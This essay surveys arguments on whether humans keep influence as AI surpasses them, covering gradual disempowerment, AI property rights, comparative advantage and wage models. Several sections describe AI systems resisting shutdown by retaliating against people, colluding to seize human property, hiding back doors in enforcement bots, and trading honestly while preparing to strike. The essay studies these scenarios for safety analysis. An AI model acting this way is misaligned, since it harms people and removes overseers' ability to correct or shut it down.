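# Whether humans can retain influence over a world of far more capable AI systems

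## What it would mean for people to keep influence

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that can do anything a person can do, and many researchers expect such systems to improve well beyond that. People steer the world today because they do its work, fight its wars and run its institutions. If AI systems did all of this better, it is unclear what say people would have. Some writers think people could keep a meaningful place through inherited law and culture, through communication that both sides understand, and through trade. Others expect each of these to weaken as AI becomes more capable, so that people lose influence in small steps, without a revolt or seizure of power. They call this process gradual disempowerment. A third group would deliberately give AI the final say. Williams (2026) calls this view "handoverism" in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism.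 I don't believe him*.

Influence is the power to change what happens. A person can be comfortable and well looked after without having any. The capability gap is how far AI systems exceed people at planning, persuading, producing and coordinating. Superintelligence, at the far end of that gap, is AI that outperforms the best humans at almost every mental task. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to extinction risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses a somewhat stronger definition, under which AI "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities", including economic, scientific and military ones. The difference matters little for questions about influence, since a system need not beat people at everything to outmanoeuvre them.

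### Survival, welfare, wealth and influence

A woman of eighty in a very good care home can have survival, welfare and some wealth but almost no influence. Her life is in little danger, her room is warm, the food is excellent, and her doctors are better than any she had in her working life. She owns shares through a pension fund, and they have done well. But she has no vote, the fund's trustees decide how to use her shares, and the home's director chooses when she eats, who visits and whether the home moves to another town. If the next director is cruel, she has no way to remove him.

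People can easily argue for one of these four things and come away believing in another. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) forecast in *Life after work* that wages will collapse while living standards soar. They published the essay on the blog of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work as soon as possible. They compare this future to Qatar, where citizens make up about 6% of the workforce, migrants make up nearly all the rest, and citizens can retire at 50 on pensions of at least $5,700 a month. If output rose tenfold, which they consider a very conservative guess, they estimate that the United States could lower its retirement age to 18 and pay each adult more than $150,000 a year.

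Barnett and colleagues expect the new wealth to spread because rich people in democracies have so far failed to block redistribution. This is a forecast about welfare, but it depends on people keeping influence, since the rich presumably failed because other people's votes counted. If those votes stopped counting, the historical record would be a poor guide to what happens next. The same evidence also weakens the hope that people could govern an AI economy by owning it, because if Barnett and colleagues are right, money buys rather little political power.

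Being rich is also different from holding a large share of the wealth. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares humanity to the landed aristocracy on the eve of the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled the government, but within one or two centuries they were at best minor players, even in countries where the change was peaceful. Owners lose their share as newcomers capture part of the new wealth. Suppose people own everything, the economy doubles, and half of what their capital earns goes to AI systems trading on their own account. People are now 50% richer, but they own only three-quarters of the total. After ten such doublings they are nearly 58 times as rich as at the start, but they own less than 6%. The one-half figure is only illustrative, though the essay's guess is that established owners capture less than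 half of new value.

Wealth leaks to newcomers only if they can save. A reader replying to *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, an essay that borrows the aristocrat comparison, objected that the newcomers of the industrial age built their wealth from wages, whereas AI systems would probably earn no more than subsistence without legal intervention. If so, people might keep nearly all the wealth but still control little. Shareholders today rarely control the firms they own, because managers know the business from the inside and have only one business to think about. *Capital Ownership* predicts that owners will have even less control when the managers are AI systems that think faster and coordinate better than they do.

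Some people in the field openly rank the four things. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule over a permanently disempowered humanity. The employee did not prefer this outcome, but thought it much better than everyone dying. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in its profile *Gradual disempowerment*, allows that some versions could look like a utopia, with happy people in a society that benevolent AI systems manage expertly. But people in such a future would have no protection against whoever or whatever took charge next. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, defines domination as illegitimate power over others, and points out that on one reading domination exists even if the powerful party never uses that power. People without influence could live well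 for a very long time, but only while someone else kept providing for them.

### How large a say, and whose

People could keep influence without staying in charge. A town might hold only 2% of the votes in a federation whose constitution nobody can amend without the town's consent. It has less say than a majority shareholder whose partners can dissolve the firm at any time, but its position is arguably better. Most hopeful writers have something like the town's position in mind. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* defends what it calls peaceful disempowerment, in which humanity's share of wealth, prestige and decision-making shrinks, eventually to a very low level, while people keep their legal rights and nobody robs or attacks them.

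Whether this counts as keeping influence depends on what the remaining rights can do. A secure right to one's own house and body gives a person a say over their own affairs, but not necessarily over where society is heading. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) offers a usable test. It argues that people need a practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates, but do not have to supervise every action or understand every component. The loss of that ability becomes permanent when there is no realistic way to restore it. By this test, a society could delegate many decisions to AI without losing anything essential, provided it could take them back.

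Doubters reply that a party too weak to keep most of the influence may also be too weak to keep a small share. The worry is fair, although the stronger party also gives up much less by respecting a small share.

Bales uses "disenfranchisement" to mean that humans lack influence over the shape of civilisation, and counts even a single dictator's whims as human influence. A world in which one man commanded all the AI systems would therefore not count as disenfranchised, though nearly everyone would have no say. Sienicki and Sienicki also leave open how influence is divided among people. So an argument that "humanity" would stay in control can be correct and still give any particular person little reassurance.

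Most individuals have never had much control over the forces that shape their lives. Fondacaro (2026), in *Would I Press the AI Button?*, makes this point against the columnist Ezra Klein, who had argued that people cannot control what they do not comprehend. Fondacaro answers that societies govern hospital scanners through regulation, licensing, liability and professional norms, not by understanding their physics. This is a good answer to the complaint that ordinary people will not understand AI, but a weaker one to Klein's larger fear that no human will, because regulators and courts have so far been able to call on human experts who understood the technology.

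### Explicit and implicit influence

People exert explicit influence when they act to get a result, for example by voting, giving orders, buying things or suing. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes this from implicit influence, which people have without trying because institutions cannot run without them. A shop sells coffee to a customer because she has money, and she has money mainly because somebody needs her work. Labour has received about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of output, so human abilities and wants drive most of both supply and demand. Governments also depend on people. A state funded by income tax has a reason to keep its taxpayers educated and productive, and a state that relies on human soldiers and police has to consider that they might refuse an order.

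Explicit influence often depends on implicit influence. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. An election changes a government because officials, judges and soldiers accept the result. If AI systems did the work of all these people, citizens could keep all their current formal rights, but exercising those rights could have less and less effect.

It is hard to judge from experience how far this would go. States that live on oil revenue are a partial example, since their rulers depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less constrained by them. Yet even those rulers need human police and officials. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the importance of implicit influence is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen it absent. For the same reason, nobody has been able to measure what explicit rights are worth on their own.

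### Three channels and a general objection

Writers who expect people to keep some influence after their labour has lost its value point to three channels. One is law and culture. These writers expect AI systems to inherit human courts, contracts, property and norms, and to have their own reasons to keep using them. *The case for AI property rights* gives one such reason, that anyone who lets seizure of property become normal has to fear that their own will be seized next.

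People could also keep influence through communication, because AI systems that learned from human writing could explain their plans in words that people can understand and check. People could then object, bargain or give better orders.

If people and AI systems traded with each other, they would keep the peace because each side had something the other wanted. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, so that both sides would gain more from many small deals over time than from fighting.

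The general objection is that all of these depend on the capability gap between humans and AI staying modest. A right protects its holder only if somebody can enforce it. An explanation helps only a listener who can tell when it is false, and an offer of trade interests only a buyer who cannot get the same thing more cheaply elsewhere. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate the objection with a story in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a city whose founding law gives most of the property and all the big decisions to mice, who vote by running across a board with the options written on it. They think anyone can predict that the humans would soon hold almost all the real power, even though nobody can say when or how the arrangement would end.

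The story of the mice is persuasive in large part because the gap in ability is so wide. It also leaves out some advantages that people have and mice lack: people build the AI systems, write the first laws those systems live under, and can try to train them to obey those laws. The story is therefore good evidence that some differences in ability are too large for formal ownership to survive. It is much weaker evidence about smaller differences, such as the one between a client and a very good lawyer, where clients do keep their houses.

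### One AI or many, a sudden or a slow rise

Much of the disagreement comes from two assumptions about how AI will develop, which writers do not always state. Those who argue from property and trade picture many AI systems with different aims, which need rules for dealing with one another. Yudkowsky and Soares find it plausible that a single AI will instead use an early lead to dominate its competitors, though they call the question hard and do not insist on this answer. They count any amount of machinery as a single AI if it "does not seriously compete with itself as it grows". A million copies of one model working toward the same end would count as one AI, and two rivals that agreed to build a joint successor would end up as one.

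If there are many AI systems, each might refrain from robbing people because the others would fear being robbed next and stop trusting it. A single dominant AI would have no peers whose trust it could lose, so it would not have this reason to refrain. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement points out that many AI systems could also agree to respect one another's property and leave people out of the agreement.

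The other assumption is about speed. Bensinger and colleagues expect AI with human-level generality to lead quickly to superintelligence, citing the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one to the strongest. But Go has fixed rules and a clear score, and a program can practise against itself without limit, none of which is true of running a ministry or a company. *Capital Ownership* assumes a transition of many decades or even centuries, because energy, computing power and the building of new infrastructure would hold the AI economy back. The two forecasts are partly compatible. AI could surpass people at planning and persuasion within a year or two and still need decades to build its factories. In that case, people might lose influence early, while the physical world still looked much as it does now.

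A slow rise would give people time to write laws and correct mistakes. It would not be enough by itself, since the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe requires no jump in ability. The speed of the rise also does not fully determine whether there will be one dominant AI or many. Several companies could make a sudden jump at about the same time, and systems that developed slowly as rivals could later merge.

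In December 2026, AI is already far ahead of people in some areas and barely ahead in others. It is strongest in mathematics and software, where a computer can often check the result. Fondacaro relays Klein's account that OpenAI's systems solved the central problems of his mathematician father's field in an afternoon; the company released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts at once. Klein also describes a physics study in which the AI insisted that the physicists had made the errors, and it was right. Similar systems are uneven in ordinary professional work, and a model that can solve an open problem may still produce a report that a careful employer would reject. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that strong reasoning does not establish reliable planning or execution, and that a system can excel at mathematics or software while having little influence outside the setting in which people use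 it. This unevenness may not last. Teslo reports that many people in San Francisco expect AI systems that improve themselves, each generation building the next, within a few months.

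## The view that law and property would protect people

### A country to retire in

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should care more about the law future machines live under than about the machines' values. Two dozen experts at a workshop that week had mostly agreed that robots must have the right values. Hanson compared the question to choosing a country. Someone who had to emigrate would ask whether anyone there wanted her skills, what things cost, and whether she would be safe from robbery and violence, rather than how the people there answer surveys about their values. If she were retiring, her skills would matter less, but her safety would matter just as much.

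Hanson applies this to two periods. While machines are about as capable as people, people should want them to be able and law-abiding, since such machines make good trading partners. Once machines are vastly more capable, people are like the retiree, with little to sell, so they live on what they own and need the machines to respect their property. Hanson thinks this could last a long time if the machines use the same law to keep the peace with people as they use among themselves. Dropping that law would hurt the machines too, because it settles their own disputes, whereas they could drop a special law for humans without hurting themselves.

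Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote *Life after work*, also compares people in such a world to today's retirees, who live on savings, investments and public pensions without selling any labour. He argues that people could do likewise by owning land, companies and shares. He adds that everyone already depends on law for protection. The rest of society could easily kill or rob any one person, but most people do not live in fear of this because society enforces rules against it.

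Neither comparison explains why the strong would keep enforcing the rules. Workers support pensions partly because they have parents and expect to grow old, and retired people vote. A lone citizen can count on millions of others who are just as weak alone and want the same protection. AI systems might have no such reasons, so the argument needs a motive that would work on systems with no fondness for people. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade with humans provides this motive. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that it comes from what AI systems need from one another.

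Even if one of them is right, retirees of this kind would not steer society. Hanson describes a "comfortable if not central place" from which people could watch.

### Why each side would strike first

Under present law, an AI system is the property of the company that made it. The company may copy, alter or delete it at will, and the police and courts would back the company. *AI Rights for Human Safety* examines the incentives this creates once an AI system has goals of its own, can plan, and is roughly as capable as people. If the system's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company gains by switching. But the system cannot pursue its goals after deletion, so it has reason to resist. Because governments would take the company's side, the system also has reason to disable many more people than just its owner. The shutdown therefore benefits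 the company but exposes everyone to the risk of retaliation.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which humans and AIs each choose whether to attack the other side or ignore it. Attacking means permanently stopping the other side from pursuing its goals, so even a quiet shutdown counts as a human attack. In each cell, the first number is the AIs' payoff and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
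|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. Attacking is better in both cases, and humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000. This is called a prisoner's dilemma. The figures are invented, and only their order matters. Their order reflects the assumptions that a winner can use what the loser would have consumed, that attacking beats defending, and that a war with two attackers destroys the most.

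Threats of punishment do not help, because an AI system that already expects deletion has little more to fear. A bare right not to be deleted does slightly better. If such a right raised what AIs get from obeying an exploitative owner from 0 to 1,500, and lowered what humans get from 5,000 to 3,500, the AIs would do better by obeying than by fighting, which brings them only 1,000. But if exploiting obedient AIs yielded a total of 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division could work, because the AIs would need more than 1,000 to obey and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer this to leaving the AIs alone. Humans also lose whatever the AIs gain from such a right, so the AIs would expect people to withdraw it when they could.

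The dilemma arises only if the AI system objects to being replaced. Developers try to train systems to accept correction, and a system that truly accepted it would have no reason to resist being shut down. Salib and Goldstein's argument concerns systems for which that training fails.

### From one clash to many small deals

Courts could not enforce a contract in which humans and AI systems promise not to destroy each other, because the winner of a war would control any courts that remained. Salib and Goldstein propose that courts enforce much smaller promises instead. People own the computers and AI systems need computing power, so an AI system might design a vaccine in return for time in a data centre. If either side cheated, the other could sue. AI systems would also need the right to hold property and to sue for harm, because a right to make contracts is little use to a party whose earnings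 anyone may take, or whom anyone may threaten with destruction.

In the model, each honest deal is worth 3 to each side. That is tiny next to 5,000, but the parties can trade again and again, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 deals each side has earned 5,001, and the choice looks like this:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
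| **AIs trade** | 0 / 5,000 | over 5,000 / over 5,000 |

Trade is now the best outcome for both sides, but war remains possible. An AI system that expects humans to attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so fear alone could start a war. Salib and Goldstein think law would help even if it could not change anyone's underlying interests, because granting rights would signal what people intend to do. People would grant these rights early, while they could still safely exploit AI systems, because AI systems have more reason to believe a signal when the sender gives something up to send it.

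The figure of 1,667 deals assumes that a gain in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein suggest in a footnote that discounting the future would generally just mean more deals, but if the discount is steep enough, no number of deals suffices. Let *d* be the discount factor, the value today of one unit that arrives a round later. An endless series of deals worth 3 each is then worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. At 0.999, the total can never pass 3,000. Frequent trade mostly solves this problem. With one deal a day, a daily factor of 0.9994 corresponds to about 0.80 a year, so even a rather impatient party would keep trading. The number of deals matters less than how the parties' yearly gains from trade compare with what they could seize.

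Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that peace also depends on the parties not knowing when trade will end. Suppose both sides knew the date on which human work would lose all value to AI systems. The AIs would gain by attacking on that date, so humans would gain by attacking just before it, and so the AIs would gain by attacking earlier still. An uncertain date is less dangerous, though the possibility that trade will end still makes future trade worth less today. Salib and Goldstein believe people might have something to sell long after AI systems outperform them at every task, but accept that the peace would fail if people did not.

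There is some evidence that trade promotes peace between groups of people. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. They also cite research finding less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other. But the groups in these studies were similar in ability, so the results are weak evidence about a world in which one side could do nearly everything better and had little to fear from the other.

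### Property among the AIs

*The case for AI property rights* makes a similar proposal without assuming that AI systems want anything from people. Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, the company that published *Life after work*, imagines a future in which human labour is worthless and people live on rent, interest and dividends. They may own land, ordinary companies and the firms that supply AI developers with chips and data, but they do not own AI systems, which earn wages and hold property themselves.

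Assadi's main example is Alaska, whose wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other forty-nine states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Many Americans care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the bigger obstacle is that people elsewhere would conclude that a majority could take everything from another state, such as Nevada, next. They would stop working and investing, as people did in Russia after the Bolsheviks seized industry and grain, and the robbers would find little to buy with what they had taken.

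On this view, a rule against robbery is a focal point, meaning that parties follow it because each expects the others to. It can hold without affection, shared values or a balance of military power. AI systems will differ in ability, and most can expect newer ones to overtake them. If they let anyone rob owners who no longer produce anything, their own savings could be taken too once they fell behind.

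Unlike Americans, who can easily picture themselves as Alaskans, AI systems may not picture themselves in the position of people. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview for the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan objects that there is an obvious line between people, who would produce nothing, and even the weakest AI systems, which would produce something. Assadi replies that the weakest AI systems will also become useless one day, and that by then they would have helped set a precedent for robbing those who are useless.

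Filan then supposes that the best AI systems do 60% of the work and will never become obsolete, so they would have nothing to fear for themselves. Assadi answers that the weaker systems would still be afraid, and might strike or demand higher wages. But the best systems could rob the weaker ones too, and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, an option human conquerors have never had. Assadi thinks the weaker systems could deter this by threatening to wreck their computers, which are easier to destroy than land. Assadi also thinks the economy may always need small, cheap models for simple work. Both think it is unclear whether valuable computers would become much harder to destroy.

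Assadi's argument therefore depends on AI systems continuing to fall behind newer ones long after people have fallen behind. An AI system that expected endless upgrades would have less reason to worry about this, and Filan suspects that designers could make AI systems much easier to upgrade than human brains. Assadi asks why people could not be upgraded too, perhaps as digital copies of their brains. That might keep some people useful, but it would hardly reassure those who wanted to stay as they are.

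### Three ways the focal point could fail

Assadi accepts that AI systems would stop respecting human property if they found a better rule to switch to, and considers three candidates. Under one, a single AI owns everything. If that AI could build whatever it needed by itself, it would not need anyone else to keep investing.

This could happen if AI systems improved their own software so quickly that one far surpassed all others. Assadi puts the chance of such a software explosion at 5–10%. Whether one occurs depends on how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Improvement accelerates if that number is above one and slows to a halt if it is below. Assadi thinks the recent number is about as likely as not to exceed one, but notes that recent progress also relied on growing supplies of chips and data, which could not expand fast enough during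 an explosion. Assadi made these personal estimates around the start of 2026, before most of that year's advances in mathematics and software, so they deserve less weight now.

AI systems might also grant property rights only to those who can coordinate far better than people can. If they could make unbreakable promises, they could agree to rob humans and spare one another, and none would have to fear being robbed next. Assadi doubts that they will coordinate so well. Even perfectly rational parties fail to strike deals when they have reason to hide their strength or cannot commit to keeping a promise. AI systems could show each other their internal parameters, but neural networks are too opaque for this to prove much. They could jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce an agreement, but one party might hide a back door in it.

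Assadi adds that a large difference in organising ability need not lead to robbery. Amazon coordinates hundreds of thousands of people, yet it does not rob a man selling ice cream alone on the beach. The example is weaker than it looks because the ice cream seller can call on police and courts that Amazon does not control, while people in the future Assadi describes would have to rely on institutions in which AI systems did most of the work.

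Finally, AI systems could recognise property for all AIs and for no humans. Assadi sees no strong reason for the world to divide this way, since AI systems will have entered society gradually, through organisations that mix them with people. Coalitions could also include both humans and AIs, or set some AI systems against others. Denying AI systems rights would make them more likely to unite, because they would all share the same grievance, and this is a good reason not to treat them as slaves. But the line between humans and AIs would remain easy to see, and no AI system could fall on the side that loses its property. This is the agreement among AI systems that Yudkowsky and Soares warn of, and it seems the hardest of the three possibilities for Assadi to rule out.

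### Trade, force and trust in one inequality

A small calculation puts the two arguments side by side. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that AI systems respect human property as long as

*g*/(1 − *d*) + *C* + *T* ≥ *W*

Here *g* is what AI systems gain each year from trade with people, and *d* is the discount factor, now for a year instead of a round. *C* is what they would lose through fighting and damage if they seized people's property. *T* is what they would lose because they no longer trusted one another with property, and *W* is the value of everything they could take.

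Let *d* be 0.95, so that a permanent yearly gain is worth 20 times its yearly amount, and let *W* be 150. Suppose seizure would cost 40 and trade brings 10 a year. Trade is then worth 200 in total, which exceeds *W* and so protects people by itself. Now suppose AI has advanced so far that trade brings only 0.1 a year and seizure costs only 1. Trade is then worth only 2 in total, so *T* must be at least 147 to make up the difference. Salib and Goldstein rest their case mainly on *g*, while Assadi rests his on *T*.

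A loss of 147 is equivalent to losing 7.35 a year. If AI systems' dealings with one another were worth 1,000 a year to them, a loss of trust that reduced this value by less than 1% would be enough to produce that loss. Assadi's argument could therefore grow stronger as the AI economy grows relative to what people own. But robbing people, a small group quite unlike any AI system, might not damage trust by even 1%. In each of Assadi's three exceptions *T* is close to zero, because a single AI has no other AI's trust to lose, very good coordinators can reassure one another, and a rule that protects every AI gives none of them cause for alarm.

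People could also try to keep *C* high. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that destroys 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. War is then worth 40% of the total to each side, so each prefers any peaceful division that gives it more than that. The human share shrinks as people's chance of winning falls. If the AIs had a 95% chance of winning the same war, it would be worth 76% to them, and the threat of war could secure people at most 24%.

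Salib and Goldstein suggest deterring an attack with a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. They expect this to hurt AI systems badly and people only modestly. The harm to people would grow as hospitals, farms and power grids came to depend on those chips.

The inequality also models a decision that AI systems make only once, but they could wait. Property that is safe this year may be unsafe in ten years if *g* and *C* keep falling, and an AI system that foresaw this could trade honestly while it prepared.

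### How law can stay in force and still fail people

Even if no AI system ever seized anything, people could still lose by lawful means, because the law itself would change. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to be subjects of law, at least in practice, since their actions will either comply with it or break it. Kolt also expects them to use law by making contracts and trying to enforce them, and to write, interpret and enforce the law itself.

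AI has already begun to play a part in making law. Kolt reports that a Brazilian city government used AI to draft legislation in 2023, that the United Arab Emirates plans to do so nationally, and that some American federal judges have used AI to research cases and draft opinions. People also asked several Claude models to help write Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude models should behave. The constitution credits these models as contributors who often wrote first drafts.

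An AI system that helps regulate finance could be lenient toward the kinds of transactions it makes itself. Because developers build most AI agents on a handful of models, the same bias could appear in statutes, court opinions and enforcement. Kolt also worries about rules that change faster than people can learn them, judgments whose reasoning people cannot follow, and duties that no human could meet. AI officials that caught every small offence would make it hard for people to practise civil disobedience, or to break a bad law in order to challenge it in court.

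Suppose a woman owns her house in a town where AI systems own most of the buildings. The courts expect every owner to take reasonable care, and they judge this by what most owners do, which is to check the whole building for thousands of hazards every hour. She cannot do this herself or afford an AI system to do it for her. After two lawsuits, over a loose roof tile and a leaking pipe, she sells the house to pay the damages. The AI owners are bound by the same rule but can comply at little expense, so none of them has reason to fear for its own property, and the loss of trust that Assadi relies on never occurs. This happens even though Hanson's condition, that people and machines share one law, is met.

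People have usually resisted such changes through politics. Salib and Goldstein observe that foreign companies and immigrants can hold secure private rights without being able to vote. Governments rarely tax them so heavily that those rights become worthless, because that would destroy the benefits of dealing with them. Salib and Goldstein make this point about AI systems under human government, but it could apply equally to people under laws that AI systems write. People's rights would then be secure only as long as AI systems gained something from dealing with people, and in the retirement scenario AI systems gain very little.

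Granting rights to AI systems could hasten this loss. Kolt warns that the approach "could backfire", and compares AI systems with corporations, which have used their legal standing to shape law for their own, sometimes antisocial, ends. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could raise the danger if an AI system used its earnings to become so strong that it had nothing to lose from war or gain from trade. So they would not give AI systems a right to copy themselves, improve themselves without oversight or keep their workings private. They also suggest barring AI systems from investing in weapons or political influence, with penalties based on how much power a violation could bring.

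Salib and Goldstein judge the net effect to be good because, in their model, war is almost certain if AI systems have no rights. Anyone who expects developers to keep their systems under control for many years should disagree, since people would be giving up real control to prevent a war that might never happen. The restrictions would also need enforcers, and if Kolt is right, many of the enforcers would be AI systems.

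Assadi hopes that rights would also push companies to build better-behaved AI. If AI systems could demand wages, a company would recover its training costs only by building systems that wanted to hand those wages over. Filan wonders whether this would in effect pause AI development, since few companies would pay to create a worker who could keep all the pay. Assadi agrees that it would, but only if it proves hard to give AI systems the right goals. Filan also points out that a company able to make AI systems give up their wages could probably make them do whatever else it wanted, so people would hardly need property law to protect them. Assadi answers that the values of later generations of AI systems may drift from those of the first, and that property law would protect people if this happened.

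### AI personhood in 2026

None of these proposals is law. Kolt notes that AI agents lack legal personhood and the standing to sue. Some websites offer a way round this by letting AI agents hire people to act for them. Laws in California and New York refer to AI models engaging in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, but they place the duties on developers. In a 2017 recommendation that did not become law, the European Parliament suggested that some robots might become "electronic persons" liable for the damage they cause.

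*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes giving AI systems a company to run instead of rights of their own. This "algorithmic corporation" could own property, make contracts and go to court. AI systems would manage it, but identifiable people would have to own it, and each of its acts would need a digital certificate that a court could trace. The paper starts from the problem that AI systems can copy themselves, merge and vanish, so a court that wants to penalise one must first be able to identify it. AI managers would have reason to guard the certificate, because the corporation would hold the money and computing power they needed for their goals.

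This arrangement would give people a stronger claim on the proceeds than if AI systems owned property outright, because human shareholders would own the corporations. Ownership alone would not let those shareholders control the AI managers, though. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, currently requires directors to be human. A board there can have AI systems prepare every decision, but its human directors must still vote.

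## The view that people would still have something to trade

Salib and Goldstein's plan for peace works only while AI systems want something that people can sell. People can offer their labour and the use of the land, companies and machines they own. Economists have known for two centuries that someone who is worse at everything can still gain from trade. People may therefore still be able to sell their labour when AI systems do every job better and faster, although it looks like the weaker of the two offers.

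### What comparative advantage guarantees

Suppose that in one hour an AI system can write 1,000 mathematical proofs or cook 500 meals, while a person can write one proof or cook two meals. The AI system gives up two proofs for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only half a proof. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in cooking, even though the AI system cooks 250 times as fast.

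If they trade one proof per meal, she cooks two meals and gets two proofs in the time she would have needed to write one. The AI system gives up two proofs for two meals, instead of the four it could have written in the time it would have needed to cook them. Both would gain at any exchange rate between half a proof and two proofs per meal.

The same numbers limit her wage. The AI system will not trade more than two proofs for a meal, because it can cook a meal itself in the time it takes to write two proofs. Her hour, in which she cooks two meals, is therefore worth at most four proofs, which the AI system writes in 14.4 seconds. If the AI system became ten times faster at proofs alone, her hour would be worth up to 40 proofs, but writing them would still take 14.4 seconds, the time it needs to cook two meals. If it also cooked ten times faster, her hour would be worth at most 1.44 seconds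 of the AI system's time.

Whether she could live on this depends on how much energy it takes to keep her alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts day and night, so someone who works eight hours a day needs roughly 0.3 kilowatt-hours of food energy for each hour worked. If the AI system draws 10 kilowatts, that energy would run it for 108 seconds, while an hour of her work saves it 14.4 seconds. If land and energy are scarce, anyone who owns them does better by running the AI system than by feeding her. If the AI system drew 100 kilowatts, her work would be worth slightly more than the energy in her food, but farming uses far more energy than the food contains.

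Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that comparative advantage means both sides gain from trade, but does not guarantee that the weaker side gains enough to eat. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace human workers in every task. When only people can work, hunger puts a floor under wages, because workers who cannot afford food die and labour becomes scarcer. If AI systems can do the same work, the floor is the cost of running them.

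A common reply is that AI systems would be too busy with more valuable work to do what people do. This would help people while computing power was scarce, but companies can build more computers. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, imagines people trading with a whole country of AI systems. If that country left all the cooking to people, its supply of proofs would keep growing but its supply of meals would not. As long as growth depended on meals, it would be worth having some AI systems cook too. If cooking a meal took them as much computing power as producing two proofs, a meal would trade for two proofs. A person could not get more than that for a meal, however rich the AI economy became.

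### When wages rise, stall or collapse

Economic models disagree about wages mainly because they assume different things will stay scarce. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models all work as small tasks that differ in how much computing they need. Machines first take over the tasks that need the least computing. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of any one holds back the rest. Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, but it also lowers them by crowding people into fewer tasks. Investment in new machines and factories makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, so what happens to wages depends on whether that investment keeps pace with automation.

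Suppose that there are always some harder tasks left for people. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, their formula gives these results:

| Share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Wages in the long run |
|---|---|
| Up to 9% | Rise at twice the rate of automation |
| Between 9% and 18% | Rise, but more slowly the faster automation goes |
| Above 18% | Fall to the return on capital and stay there |

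The 18% is the model's long-run growth rate of capital. If machines take over tasks faster than that, labour stops being scarce, and a worker earns only what an equivalent amount of machinery would.

Korinek and Suh also simulate four scenarios. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output and wages both grow by about 2% a year, much as they have for the past century. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If this takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, AI quickly takes over a large block of tasks but leaves many harder ones. Wages collapse, then start to recover around year nine, once investment has caught up. A fall in wages would therefore not prove that people had permanently lost their economic value.

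These results assume that people can build more of everything except workers. Korinek and Suh then add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that receives 10% of income. Even at the slow, familiar pace of automation, wages then peak after about ten years, and labour stops being scarce after 25. In a separate case, AI speeds up research, and technology improves so fast that wages rise again. Korinek and Suh think both effects are likely but do not model them together.

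Barnett's pessimism about wages also rests on the fact that some resources, such as land, are fixed. If the number of workers (human and AI) and the stock of machines both grow a hundredfold while land stays the same, each worker has less land to work with and adds less to output. Before the Industrial Revolution, this effect kept most people close to subsistence. Better technology can offset the effect for a long time, but Barnett argues that technology must eventually approach physical limits. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In January 2025, Barnett put the chance that wages would fall below subsistence at one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

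Land might take a very long time to have this effect. In Barnett's equation, if labour and machines both grow by a factor *s* and technology does not change, wages change by a factor of *s*⁻ᶜ, where *c* is the share of income that goes to land and other natural resources. That share is now about 5%, so a millionfold expansion would only halve wages, and reducing them tenfold would take an expansion by a factor of 10²⁰. But the equation assumes that this share stays constant. If AI systems needed land or energy that nothing else could replace, the owners of those resources would receive a growing share of income and wages would fall much sooner.

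The economist Philip Trammell shows that full automation does not settle the question by itself. Let *K* be the quantity of machines and *L* the quantity of labour, with *A* and *B* measuring how productive each is. One possible economy produces

*Y* = (√(*AK*) + √(*BL*))²

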